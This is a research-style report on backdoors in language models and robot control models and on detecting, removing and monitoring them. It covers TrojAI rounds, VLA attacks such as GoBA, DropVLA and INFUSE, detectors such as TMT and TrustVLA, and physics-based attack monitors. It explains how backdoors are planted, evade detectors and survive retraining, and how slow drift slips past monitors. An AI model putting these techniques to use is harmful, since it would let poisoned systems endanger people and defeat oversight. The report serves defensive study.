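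The first round, LavaWorld, used a grid with a line of deadly lava across it and one safe gap. The agent received the 7 × 7 squares in front of it as a block of numbers. If it reached the goal at step t, out of at most T, it earned 1 − 0.9t/T, so quicker routes earned a higher reward. With the trigger present, the agent earned its reward by entering the lava. The trigger rescaled the agent's whole view, changing every number o to ao + b. An attacker would need to alter the signal between the sensor and the network to produce it.

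The later triggers were features that could occur in the agent's surroundings. In the second round, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which random placement rarely produced. In the third, the agent had to remember an object from one room and find it again at the end of a corridor, and certain wall colours along the way made it choose wrongly.

The fourth round had the most realistic robot, a simulated vehicle with two driven wheels and a third that rolled freely. It moved through continuous space, using a simulated laser scanner to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered around it. If those objects held fixed positions beside or behind the vehicle, it drove at the obstacle instead. An attacker could activate an equivalent backdoor in a warehouse by having two people walk alongside the robot.

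| Round | Trigger | Secret test models | Best team's ROC-AUC | Average of strong entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | Rescaled view | 238 | 1.00 | Not given |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | Cross of lava squares | 296 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | Wall colours | 48 | 0.981 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | Objects flanking or following | 80 | 0.999 | 0.950 |

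The best-team figures are averages over that team's entries in the last three rounds. They include only entries that had already scored at least 0.85 and passed a second accuracy threshold, so they don't measure how the weaker entries performed.

The research institute SRI built one of the most successful detectors, which does not search for a trigger. It gave each agent ordinary observations and calculated how strongly each number in them influenced the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Clean agents reacted to nearby lava as something to avoid, but in one illustrated case a backdoored agent did not, even with no trigger in view. A classifier trained on these sensitivities scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on the randomised version, with no retuning. The plain weight statistics scored 0.99 and 0.95.

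Detectors with high ROC-AUC scores still misclassified a fair number of agents. In the Safety Gymnasium round, eight strong detectors classified 80 agents, and about one in ten classifications was wrong. Their accuracy was 84% on agents that succeeded in at least 98.5% of attempts in one of the two test environments, and 94% on agents with a lower success rate there. Agents that earned more reward were also harder to classify in the memory round. In that round, 12 of 17 strong detectors misclassified one agent with a particular pattern of wall colours. These results suggest that the best-performing robots, which owners would naturally prefer, may also be the hardest to check.

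These results don't transfer directly to VLA models. The 240 Safety Gymnasium agents were about one megabyte each, and OpenVLA is roughly 14,000 times larger. The agents also had only a handful of possible triggers, simple sensors and no language. Weight analysis worked less well as image classifiers grew, so near-perfect scores on such small networks are weak evidence about large ones.

### Language models

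Many robots use a language model to plan tasks. A backdoor in that model could make it produce a harmful plan, which the robot's control model would carry out even if it had no backdoor itself. The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's intended output because there are too many possible trigger phrases to try them all.

Suppose a backdoor makes a planner write "release the load at once" whenever a secret phrase appears. During training, the model learns a sequence in which each word makes the next almost certain. BAIT appends one possible first word to each of a set of unrelated prompts and checks which word the model predicts next. After "release", the backdoored model predicts "the load at once" for nearly every prompt, while a clean model's predictions vary with the prompt. BAIT tries every entry in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if it finds a sequence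 whose probability stays high throughout.

On 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. The BAIT team could reach three of the models, all commercial, only through OpenAI's online service, so the method doesn't depend on reading the weights. But the team had prepared 113 of the 125 models itself, planting backdoors in some and training clean counterparts. The blind test was TrojAI's April 2024 round, in which BAIT scored 1.00.

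That round had only 12 secret models. If six of them were clean and a detector flagged none of the six, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The backdoors were also easy to find, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. The evaluators had trained fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" into the backdoored models, which would complete the phrase after seeing only "mercury". An SRI detector that measured this kind of memorisation also scored 1.00.

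The evaluators then made the backdoored behaviour less formulaic. One trigger caused a model to answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented, related product. The model wrote advertisements that weren't in its training data, so a scanner had no fixed sentence to recover. In the October 2024 round of instruction-following models, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6. The change in the backdoors is a likely reason for the drop, though teams also had only 11 published examples to learn from. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be as abstract as a topic of conversation.

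They also studied linear probes on 40 language models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's outputs, called activations, with the weights chosen to separate two groups of examples. The best ROC-AUC scores averaged 0.935 overall, with an average of 0.998 for backdoors trained one way and 0.865 for those trained another way. An owner who doesn't know how a backdoor was trained can't tell which figure applies.

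### Natural trojans

Many of TrojAI's false alarms came from "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody planted. The evaluators tried to make these rarer by training accurate networks that resisted adversarial patterns, but the problem persisted. In object detection, a patch computed for a clean network could succeed more than half the time. The patches that scanners reconstructed from real backdoors often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, because the evaluators had trained those backdoors to respond to one exact pattern. A success rate of 60% could therefore mean either a planted backdoor or an ordinary weakness.

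The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural differences between classes. Suppose a network classifies parcels as fragile or ordinary, and every fragile parcel in its training images had a red label. A scanner finds that a red patch makes the network classify ordinary parcels as fragile. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of internal activations that swaps the network's classifications when exchanged between fragile and ordinary parcels. It then does the same for ordinary parcels with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch only reproduces a difference the network was supposed to learn, and Ex-Ray dismisses the alarm, even though anyone could exploit the shortcut with a red label. Adding this step improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

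### Tuning to the test

A detector can score well because it has learned the peculiarities of the networks it was trained on. In the image round of February 2021, one team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the published networks but poorly on both secret sets. Its next entry did worse on the published networks but well enough on the secret ones to meet the round's target. Reese and colleagues found little sign that teams used repeated submissions to extract answers from the leaderboard, because in the cases they examined, scores on the first secret set weren't much better than on the second.

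The evaluators also ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on networks from the other rounds. Detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly in the others, though one team's entries became more general from round to round. Moving from images to text took far more work, because a method that adjusts pixels can't be applied to sentences. SRI's sensitivity method transferred well between the two lava grids, but these had the same goal, hazard and way of moving.

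A robot maker who bought a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 would therefore need to test it again on the type of model its robots use. To do this, the maker would have to train clean and backdoored versions of that model, as the evaluators did for every round. Researchers have begun to do this on a small scale for VLA models.

### Why nobody could certify a removal

From 2024, TrojAI also tested software that tries to remove a backdoor. It scored each repair by its fidelity, which is the fraction of the attack success rate eliminated multiplied by the fraction of normal accuracy kept. If a repair cut a trigger's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, the fidelity would be 0.9 × 0.947, or 0.85.

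For image classifiers, the best method Reese and colleagues describe corrected a network's activations while it ran, using 300 clean images for comparison. Triggers then succeeded 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was at least 96%. Language models were much harder to repair. The top entry on the leaderboard in December 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time in its repaired models. Another entry reduced this rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-choice general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

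Results may have improved since. Anti-BAD was a contest in repairing backdoored language models, with a development phase from November 2025 to January 2026. Simply averaging the weights of several backdoored models scored 81 overall, compared with 87 for models trained on clean data, and the top entry scored higher than the clean models.

The evaluators could calculate these scores because they had planted the trigger and could count how often it still worked. An owner who has repaired a suspect model doesn't know the trigger and so can't run this test, and the model might have a second trigger that the repair missed. Some TrojAI image classifiers had four. Reese and colleagues therefore consider complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

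### Backdoors chosen by the evaluators

TrojAI's evaluators trained a further 28,235 networks that they left out of the rounds. Some were extras, and others fell short on accuracy or on how often the trigger worked, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page on these networks. The official rounds therefore favoured backdoors that worked reliably, but an attacker doesn't have to follow TrojAI's recipes.

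When the evaluators tested 12 models with less reliable backdoors, detectors that had previously scored 1.0 scored lower, in the worst case close to chance. A trigger that works only one time in three could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, for example by showing a warehouse robot the same object every morning until it works.

An attacker who knows how detectors work can also design a backdoor to evade them. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger through small improvements. This works because a backdoored network's output usually changes slowly around a triggered input, so a partly correct patch already has some effect. One of the TrojAI teams built an attack called GRASP that makes the backdoor respond only when the trigger is almost exact, so a partly correct patch no longer guides the search. GRASP evaded the gradient-based detectors the team tested without making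 the backdoor less effective.

The tests also covered very few of the models the evaluators could have built. In the February 2021 image round, Reese and colleagues counted about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they controlled, such as the number of categories and the type of trigger, but analysed only about 300 networks. That is enough to compare detectors, but too few to measure the very low false alarm rates that a large fleet needs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean model in a thousand, an evaluator would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI's largest secret test set had 504 models, roughly half of them clean.

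## Experiments with backdoored robot control models

Since 2025, researchers have gone beyond TrojAI's small simulated agents and planted backdoors in VLA models and in language models that send commands to robots. A few have built detectors for these backdoors. Most of these tests use LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does tabletop jobs such as putting a soup tin in a basket. Its tasks come in groups of ten, of which LIBERO-10 has the longest ones.

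### Failed tasks, new goals and dropped objects

The backdoor in *BadVLA* (2025) makes the robot fail at its task when a trigger appears. The trigger is either a block of pixels in the camera image, a red mug, or a red stick. The arm starts out normally, then drifts off course and misses its grasp. Backdoored versions of OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of their tasks without the trigger, about as many as clean versions, but at most 5% with it.

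The paper gives average attack success rates of 98.3% for the pixel block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick. These are not simple shares of triggered trials. If S is the backdoored model's task success and C is the clean model's, the rate is

(1 − S with trigger / C with trigger) × (S without trigger / C without trigger)

with a maximum of 1. In the LIBERO-10 test with the stick, the clean model succeeded 96.7% of the time whether or not the stick was in view. The backdoored model succeeded 93.3% of the time without it and 5% with it, which gives 0.948 × 0.965, or 91.5%. The rate therefore falls if the backdoor harms the robot's ordinary work. Every failed task counts towards it, whatever the robot did instead.

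*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack that gives the robot a new goal. When the robot sees the trigger, a box with a toxic-material label, it ignores its instruction, picks up the box and puts it on the right side of the table. The attacker only has to add recordings to the training data and needs no access to the model. On π0, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, the robot achieved the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered runs on average. On OpenVLA the figure was 58.4%, but in most of the other runs the robot reached for the box and failed to grasp or place it, so the gap probably comes more from poor handling than from resistance to the attack.

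In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a robot arm perform a single movement, opening its gripper while carrying something. They altered only 0.31% of the training recordings, so someone who checked 100 of them at random would have had about a 27% chance of seeing an altered one. The gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance in at least 98.67% of simulated runs. The attack worked much less well when the trigger appeared in a part of the image where the altered recordings had never shown it. The researchers also tested the attack on a real Franka arm with a moving camera, but there they made the much weaker claim of "non-trivial attack efficacy".

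Reviewing the recordings by eye may not help either. In Xu, Shang and colleagues' *SilentDrift* (2026), the poisoned motions look the same as successful demonstrations. An inspector who tries out suspicious objects can also miss a two-part trigger. The backdoor in *AttackVLA*, which its developers tested on physical robots and in simulators, needs both an object in view and a phrase in the instruction. Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting position as the trigger, which requires no object or phrase.

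| Backdoor | Effect | Attack success | Normal performance | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Task fails | 96.1% to 98.3%, by the formula above | 93% to 100% of tasks completed | Simulators |
| GoBA | Robot moves a different object | 97.0% on π0, 58.4% on OpenVLA | From 0.3 points below the clean model to 5.2 above | Simulator |
| DropVLA | Gripper opens early | 98.67% to 99.83% | 98.50% to 99.17% of the clean model's success rate | Simulator; real arm without the same near-certain result |
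| SilentDrift | Movement drifts off course | 93.2% | 95.3% of tasks completed | Simulator |

### Planners that send commands to robots

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the language model that plans a robot's steps. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes three ways to do this: planting misleading examples in the model's prompt, supplying a compromised component, or interfering with training. *MuTRAP* (2025) put several triggers into one planner, which still had a high task success rate when none was present. *BEAT* used household objects as triggers for planners that take in images. Once the trigger object appears in view, the planner keeps following the attacker's plan over many steps.

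In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that exists only in the robot's memory, a particular sequence of three of its own past movements. Their planner steered simulated four-legged robots out of a room and received a list of each robot's recent movements to keep it from going in circles. The researchers added a rule to the planner's hidden standing instructions that told it to stop the robot after that sequence.

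The researchers tested three robots, three language models and three rooms, with ten runs of each combination with the trigger and ten without. In 269 of the 270 runs meant to include the trigger, the robot failed to leave the room within four minutes. In the other run, it left before the researchers had activated the trigger. Without the trigger, 240 of 270 runs succeeded. The researchers did not test a planner without the planted rule, so it is unknown whether the rule contributed to the 30 failures. They also wrote the trigger sequence into the robot's memory by hand, so the results don't show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

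Examining this planner's weights would reveal nothing, because the attacker never changed them. Anyone who read the standing instructions would see the rule at once, but an owner who rents the planner from an outside provider normally can't read them. Testing every possible command sequence could reveal a short trigger, but not a long one. A planner with six possible commands has only 216 sequences of three, but about 60 million sequences of ten. Obidov and colleagues suggest that the company hosting the planner could scan its instructions, or that the robot could clear its memory from time to time, but they have not tested either idea.

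### Why detectors for image classifiers transfer badly

Trigger inversion needs a list of categories to try, and a VLA model has none. At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Each number can take 256 values, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible outputs per step, and a task can last hundreds of steps. There is also no single correct output to compare with because, as Zhou and colleagues point out in the GoBA paper, many different paths can complete the same task.

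A movement that is harmful at one moment may be correct at another. The robot has to open its gripper to put a tin in a basket, and DropVLA only makes it do so too early. Under GoBA, the robot makes ordinary pick-and-place movements but with the wrong object, so a monitor that checks only motion would miss the attack.

*TMT* (October 2026) introduced a detector for VLA models and compared it with older methods. The researchers fitted each detector to normal runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks, then tested it on the other tasks. The table gives the results for four detectors originally built for image or language models, with false alarm rates in brackets.

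| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.6% (0%) | 4.0% (0%) | 0.8% (2.0%) |
| TeCo | 0.6% (7.7%) | 5.7% (0.9%) | 6.0% (1.6%) |
| DeDe | 0.6% (3.4%) | 2.0% (6.9%) | 0% (0%) |
| DUP-MS | 0% (0.3%) | 4.9% (0%) | 1.6% (2.0%) |

STRIP alters an image in several ways and measures how much the prediction varies. In a classifier, a trigger tends to keep the prediction at the attacker's category, so a prediction that hardly varies is suspicious. A VLA model's triggered movement, however, changes from moment to moment, as normal movement does.

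Poorly set thresholds caused some of the failures. STRIP had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on GoBA, so it ranked most triggered runs above clean ones, but its threshold was too high to catch them. When the researchers fitted the threshold to normal runs of every task, STRIP detected 80.4% of triggered runs with 3% false alarms. DUP-MS had a ROC-AUC of 0.001 on BadVLA, so it rated almost every triggered run as more normal than the clean ones. Reversing its scores would have separated the two almost perfectly, but an owner who had never seen a triggered run would have no reason to reverse them.

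### How TMT works

Like a linear probe, TMT reads the model's activations while the robot works, but it is trained only on runs in which no trigger appeared. The owner has to supply these runs, which can include some where the robot failed at its task. TMT doesn't need a clean copy of the model or a description of the trigger.

A VLA model turns its images and instruction into tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that represents a patch of an image or a piece of text. The tokens then pass through the model's layers, each of which revises them. TMT computes one score for the tokens as they enter and another for how a layer revises them.

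For the first score, a small network f learns the pattern of normal tokens. During training, the software mixes the tokens X with random noise ε to make Z = (1 − t)X + tε, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict ε − X from Z, t and c, where c is the average token from the robot's previous query. When the robot is working, TMT adds no noise. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then −X, and the score is the average squared error:

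s = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (Nd)

N is the number of tokens, and each token contains d numbers. If a single token is (0.6, −0.2) and the network predicts (−0.5, 0.1), the errors are 0.1 and −0.1 and the score is 0.01. If the token is unlike those in the normal runs, the network might predict (−0.1, 0.1), which gives a score of 0.13.

For the second score, another network learns how each layer normally changes the tokens. It takes Hₗ, the tokens at layer l, and predicts (Hₗ₊₁ − Hₗ)/σₗ, where σₗ is the usual size of the change at that layer. TMT averages the squared error over only the tokens with the largest errors, so hundreds of normal tokens don't mask a trigger that disturbs a small patch of the image.

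TMT computes this second score at only one pair of neighbouring layers, which it chooses after an incident. After fitting, the robot continues doing tasks that were in the normal runs until the first score flags a run as suspicious. TMT then measures how far each pair of layers departed from normal during that run. If the departures are large enough, it treats the run as a confirmed incident and from then on monitors the pair that departed most. No person has to confirm that an attack took place, so an odd but harmless run could in principle lead TMT to monitor the wrong layers.

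TMT bases its alarm thresholds on normal runs that the owner has held back. For the first score, it takes the highest value in each run, finds the level that 99% of these values stay below, and adds a margin for their spread. For the second, it works out how rarely a normal run reaches a score as high as the one observed and compares the result with a preset limit. TMT raises an alarm as soon as either score passes its threshold.

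### How well TMT detected the three backdoors

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA. The table compares fitting on every task with fitting on three LIBERO-10 tasks and testing on the rest. False alarm rates are again in brackets, and the delay is the average number of model queries between the trigger and the alarm.

| Backdoor | Fitted on every task | Tested on new tasks | New tasks, first score only | Delay on new tasks |
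|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% (1.6%) | 100% (0.57%) | 100% (0.57%) | 0 |
| GoBA | 95.4% (0.6%) | 83.43% (8.57%) | 0.57% (1.14%) | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | 100% (1.25%) | 73.6% (0%) | 15.2% (0%) | 5.68 |

BadVLA was the easiest to detect, probably because the attack works by making the model's internal representations of triggered images very different from those of normal images. On new tasks, the first score alone missed almost every GoBA run and most DropVLA runs. Detecting those runs required the second score, which is available only after an incident. An owner whose robot has never been attacked would have to rely on the first score, or stage an attack to choose the layers.

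At a false alarm rate of 8.57%, a fleet that made 1,000 clean runs a day would produce about 86 false alarms. If one more run each day contained GoBA's trigger, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Collecting normal runs of every task the robot does would greatly reduce false alarms, since the rate for GoBA was then only 0.6%. The true false alarm rate for DropVLA could be higher than the measured rate of zero. The percentages in the paper fit a test with 250 clean runs, and a detector with a true rate of 1.2% would have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms in that many runs.

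The delay matters most for DropVLA because the gripper opens almost as soon as the trigger appears. An alarm five or six queries later would often come after the object had fallen. For GoBA, an alarm within the first query or so could stop the arm before it reached the box.

The researchers also ran π0.5, the successor to π0, on a real WidowX arm. They fitted TMT to normal runs of two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. In one demonstration, the robot was told to put a carrot in a pot, but picked up a knife instead when an aubergine was on the table. TMT and RND, a much simpler method that looked only at the robot's state, both detected every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. In the simulator, RND had caught 0.57% of GoBA runs and wrongly flagged 37.43% of clean ones, so the real-arm test was probably easy. It also didn't cover BadVLA or DropVLA.

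*TMT* describes its comparison with other detectors as "post-hoc". If the researchers chose some details of the comparison after seeing results, those choices may partly explain TMT's lead over the other methods.

### Repairing the image and checking the plan

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is meant to keep the robot working after a trigger is detected. It measures how uncertain the model is about each patch of the image at each layer as V/(E + 2V), where V is the number of possible output tokens and E is the total evidence for them, so uncertainty falls as the evidence grows. Uncertainty varies from patch to patch in a normal scene, but it became almost uniform in the later layers when BadVLA's trigger was in view.

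When the score leaves its normal range, TrustVLA hides regions of the image one at a time, each covering at most about 6% of it. If hiding a region brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA paints over that region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. If hiding each region fails to restore the score, TrustVLA switches to a fail-safe mode.

In its developers' tests, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with the BadVLA backdoor and all 2,000 runs with another backdoor, INFUSE, and raised no false alarms. It increased task success under BadVLA's trigger from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%. On a real robot arm, the trigger cut success to one run in 30 on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 runs on one task and 24 of 30 on the other, compared with 17 and 28 when no trigger was present.

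The TMT researchers got very different results when they ran TrustVLA on other backdoors. It matched TMT on BadVLA, but on new tasks it caught only 18% of GoBA runs while wrongly flagging 50.86% of clean ones, and it caught 0.4% of DropVLA runs. Fitting it to every task hardly improved its detection of GoBA. The TMT researchers adapted TrustVLA themselves, so it may not have performed as well as it could. Even so, the most likely explanation is that uniform uncertainty is typical of backdoors like BadVLA but not of backdoors in general.

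A plan checker needs no access to the model's weights. In Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues' *PROTEA* (2026), a trusted language model judges a robot's plan one action at a time. The software first filters out objects unrelated to the plan, then updates a record of the scene after each action. The record matters because a harmful plan can consist of steps that look harmless individually. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table, do several other chores and then serve coffee in the same cup.

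To test such checkers, the researchers started from 750 household plans and inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between the harmful ones. They first asked six language models to judge each plan in a single pass. For each model, at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful, but three models missed a large share of the harmful plans. The small GPT-4o-mini caught more of them than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so size didn't explain the difference.

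The researchers wrote the harmful steps themselves, so the test doesn't show how well a checker would work against a backdoored planner. A plan checker also can't detect harm introduced while the robot carries out a harmless plan. For example, DropVLA's trigger could make the arm drop a glass that the plan said to carry to the table. The checker and the planner should come from different base models, because one backdoor could otherwise affect both.

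### Long service, large fleets and informed attackers

All these detectors have had only short tests. A warehouse robot picking one item a minute would complete as many runs in an hour as there were clean runs in TMT's real-arm test. Over months, the lighting, packaging and camera position all change. TMT did worse on new tasks than on familiar ones, so these gradual changes might also cause errors. A model update changes the internal numbers on which the scores depend, so the owner would need to collect new normal runs and probably choose the layers again.

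Nobody has tested these methods on a large fleet. Robots with identical weights could perhaps share one confirmed incident, so that each robot would not have to be attacked first. But if the software had mistakenly confirmed a harmless run as an attack, every robot would monitor the wrong layers.

The most serious gap is the lack of tests against attackers who know the detector. The three backdoors in TMT's tests are older than TMT, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker could try to train a backdoor that keeps both scores in their normal range, much as GRASP evaded trigger inversion. Fu and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to TrustVLA, as well as triggers that tint the whole image or can't be separated from the task's objects.

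### Retraining a backdoor away

*TMT* also reports an attempt to remove the three backdoors. The researchers made two copies of the backdoored model, a frozen teacher and a student. They ran two copies of each simulated scene side by side, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher saw only the clean scene, and the software carried out the teacher's movements in both scenes. The student then learned to produce the teacher's movements from either view.

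With the trigger present, the robot completed at most 0.4% of its tasks before retraining and 92.2% to 95.5% afterwards. Its success on clean scenes changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. The method requires the trigger but not a clean model, so it would suit an owner who had recorded an attack and could recreate the scene. A second trigger might still work after retraining.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger could train the model further on clean recordings, which many owners do anyway to adapt it to their own tasks. In *BadVLA*'s own tests, average attack success was still between 90.6% and 97.9% after this retraining. But in *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that BadVLA's attack success on LIBERO was only 31.7% after ordinary retraining on clean data. They say BadVLA depends on the attacker having some influence over the later training, which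 may explain the disagreement.

Their own backdoor, INFUSE, survives retraining much better. They found that retraining changes some parts of a VLA model 100 to 1,000 times less than others, and they put the backdoor in the parts that change least. After clean retraining, attack success averaged 95.3% on LIBERO with OpenVLA and 85.9% with π0.5. When they spread the backdoor across the whole model instead, attack success with OpenVLA was 42.2%.

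On a real Franka arm, the attack success rate was 79.8%, calculated using BadVLA's formula. But even the clean model succeeded in only 29.3% of those runs, so a failure caused by the trigger would have been hard to distinguish from the robot's ordinary failures.

Resetting part of the model to earlier values does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Zhou and colleagues reset a fifth of INFUSE's modules and still measured 90.4% attack success. When Fu and colleagues ran their version of the test, the trigger's effect fell to 20.9% on one group of tasks but remained at 98.9% on another. An owner who has retrained a downloaded model therefore has no good reason to assume the backdoor is gone.

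### Ownership marks

Some developers plant hidden behaviour for a legitimate reason, as an ownership mark that helps them prove a rival has copied their model. In one common kind of mark, the developer trains the model to respond unusually to secret inputs and later tries those inputs on a suspected copy. For example, a robot maker could train its control model to give the gripper a quarter turn whenever a card with a certain pattern lies on the table. A model trained independently would be very unlikely to do this.

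The mark works the same way as a backdoor. The card is a trigger, the quarter turn is a planted response, and the mark is useful only if it stays hidden and survives retraining. A detector such as TMT responds to unusual activity inside the model and has no information about the developer's motive, so it might well raise an alarm when the card appears. Whether that alarm is correct depends on how the evaluator has labelled the model. TMT's tests included only malicious backdoors, so they did not measure a false alarm rate for marked models.

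As with the secret support channel, the owner's consent is the best way to distinguish a legitimate mark from a backdoor, so the contract should disclose the mark and describe how the robot will respond to it. Even a secret mark like this one would not meet Zdziarski's test of access, because a quarter turn of the gripper gives nobody control of the robot.

A developer can't publish the pattern on the card, because a thief could then remove the mark by retraining the model. The developer could instead give the card to an independent laboratory, which would check in a simulator and on a real arm that the response is harmless. The owner could then attribute any alarm caused by the card to the mark. However, a laboratory that tested only the card would miss a second behaviour that needs both the card and a particular phrase in the instruction.

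## Laboratory and field tests of monitors that compare motion with physics

A monitor that compares a robot's motion with the predictions of a physics model needs no access to the control model's weights or activations, so an owner can use one even if the control model runs on somebody else's server. Engineers have tried such monitors on industrial arms, drones, rovers and small cars, mostly in simulators and short trials. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) describes an early monitor that ran on a small wheeled laboratory robot and detected attacks on its sensors and motors with negligible delay.

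### Janus, a monitor inside the robot's controller

An industrial arm usually has two controllers. The high-level controller calculates a target position for each joint at each instant. The low-level controller, a microcontroller, adjusts the torque (turning force) of the motors to keep the joints at those positions. An intruder who takes over the low-level controller can also switch off a monitor that runs there as ordinary software.

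*Janus*, by Longari, Jannone and colleagues, protects the monitor with TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides one chip into a secure part and a normal part. Software in the normal part can't reach anything assigned to the secure part. The robot's control code runs in the normal part and the monitor runs in the secure part. The secure part receives the position and motor-current readings first, then passes them to the control code. A protected timer regularly interrupts the control code and starts the monitor. If the monitor detects an attack, it stops the motors until someone restarts the robot.

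Janus estimates how much torque the planned movement doesn't account for. The method, called a state observer, comes from earlier work on detecting motor failures and collisions. For a single joint with constant inertia J and no gravity, the residual is

r(t) = K [Jω(t) − Jω(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + r) ds]

where ω is the joint's speed, τ is the motor torque and K is a number the engineer chooses. Jω is the joint's momentum. As long as the expected torque explains every change in momentum, r stays at zero. If an attack adds a foreign torque τₐ, the residual follows

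dr/dt = K(τₐ − r)

and so climbs towards τₐ. With K at 20 per second and a foreign torque of 10 newton metres, the residual reaches 6.3 after 0.05 seconds and 9.5 after 0.15 seconds. The full version also accounts for gravity and for the forces that moving links exert on each other.

The researchers simulated a two-jointed arm whose two links were each one metre long and weighed 50 kilograms. They tried 14 attacks on each of four paths: a straight line, a triangle, a square and an S-shape. Of the three alarm signals they compared, the residual accumulated over the whole movement caught 50 of the 56 attacks, the plain residual caught 47 and a smoothed residual caught 46. The table gives the results for the accumulated signal.

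| Attack | Missed | Delay when caught | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed control settings | 3 of 16 | 0.09 to 9.38 seconds | 44 mm |
| Noise or a sudden jump in position readings | 0 of 16 | 0.01 to 0.04 seconds | 2 mm |
| Gradual drift in position readings | 3 of 8 | 0.07 to 2.35 seconds | 281 mm |
| Noise in the motor commands | 0 of 8 | 0.08 to 0.83 seconds | 5 mm |
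| Motor torque held constant | 0 of 8 | 0.13 to 0.39 seconds | 52 mm |

Gradual drift was the hardest to detect because the residual depends on how fast the reading drifts, not on how far it has drifted. A slow enough drift can stay below the threshold while the arm keeps moving further off its path. Longari and colleagues argue that such attacks pose limited physical danger but could still cause defects in products. Their view of the danger seems optimistic for an arm that works beside people, since a deviation of 28 centimetres could be enough for it to reach someone.

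There were no false alarms, but only because the researchers had set the thresholds high enough to prevent them on these four paths. The thresholds also rose during each movement, by about fiftyfold in ten seconds for the plain residual, so an attack that began late might have been harder to catch.

To measure the overhead, the researchers ran the monitor on a development board. Each check took 1.408 milliseconds, including 0.012 milliseconds to switch between the two parts of the chip. This fits within a 10-millisecond control cycle, but a controller with a 1-millisecond cycle would need a faster chip.

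They also measured the motor torques of a real six-joint arm during normal work. The arm's residuals were about a thousandth of the thresholds, which suggests that ordinary modelling errors would rarely set off an alarm. But they attacked only the simulated arm.

### Drones and ground vehicles

Much of the work on moving vehicles builds on a monitor called Control Invariants, which uses a linear model of how a vehicle responds to commands, fitted to data from a few test missions. The monitor adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual motion over a window of a few seconds, raises an alarm if their average is too high, and then starts a new window. Its developers tested it on ten drones and rovers, four of them real. It detected every attack, taking 0.2 seconds on average, and raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle.

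In individual tests on a real drone, the monitor detected false motion-sensor readings and false motor signals within 0.1 seconds. A corrupted control setting took 1.1 seconds to detect because its effect on the flight built up gradually. On a rover, the monitor detected false satellite positions after 0.6 seconds.

These attacks were fairly abrupt. *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020) showed that monitors which must tolerate wind and sensor noise can miss slow deviations and irregular delays. The experiments used eight vehicles, three of them real.

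SAVIOR, a later monitor, addresses both weaknesses of Control Invariants, its linear model and its habit of starting afresh after each window. It uses the nonlinear equations of flight or driving and keeps a running total called a CUSUM:

S(k + 1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

Here r(k) is the residual at step k, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. Suppose that b is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 5 and an attacker holds the residual at 0.8. The total grows by 0.3 per reading and passes the threshold at the 17th reading. A monitor that summed the residuals in separate batches of ten, with an alarm limit of 10 per batch, would reach 8 each time and never raise an alarm.

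Tests of SAVIOR used a drone, a small self-driving car and a simulator. In the paper's examples, it detected false satellite positions after 0.2 seconds and a false camera image after 0.1 seconds. On the drone, it could detect nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%, while the older method could do so only with a rate of about 40%.

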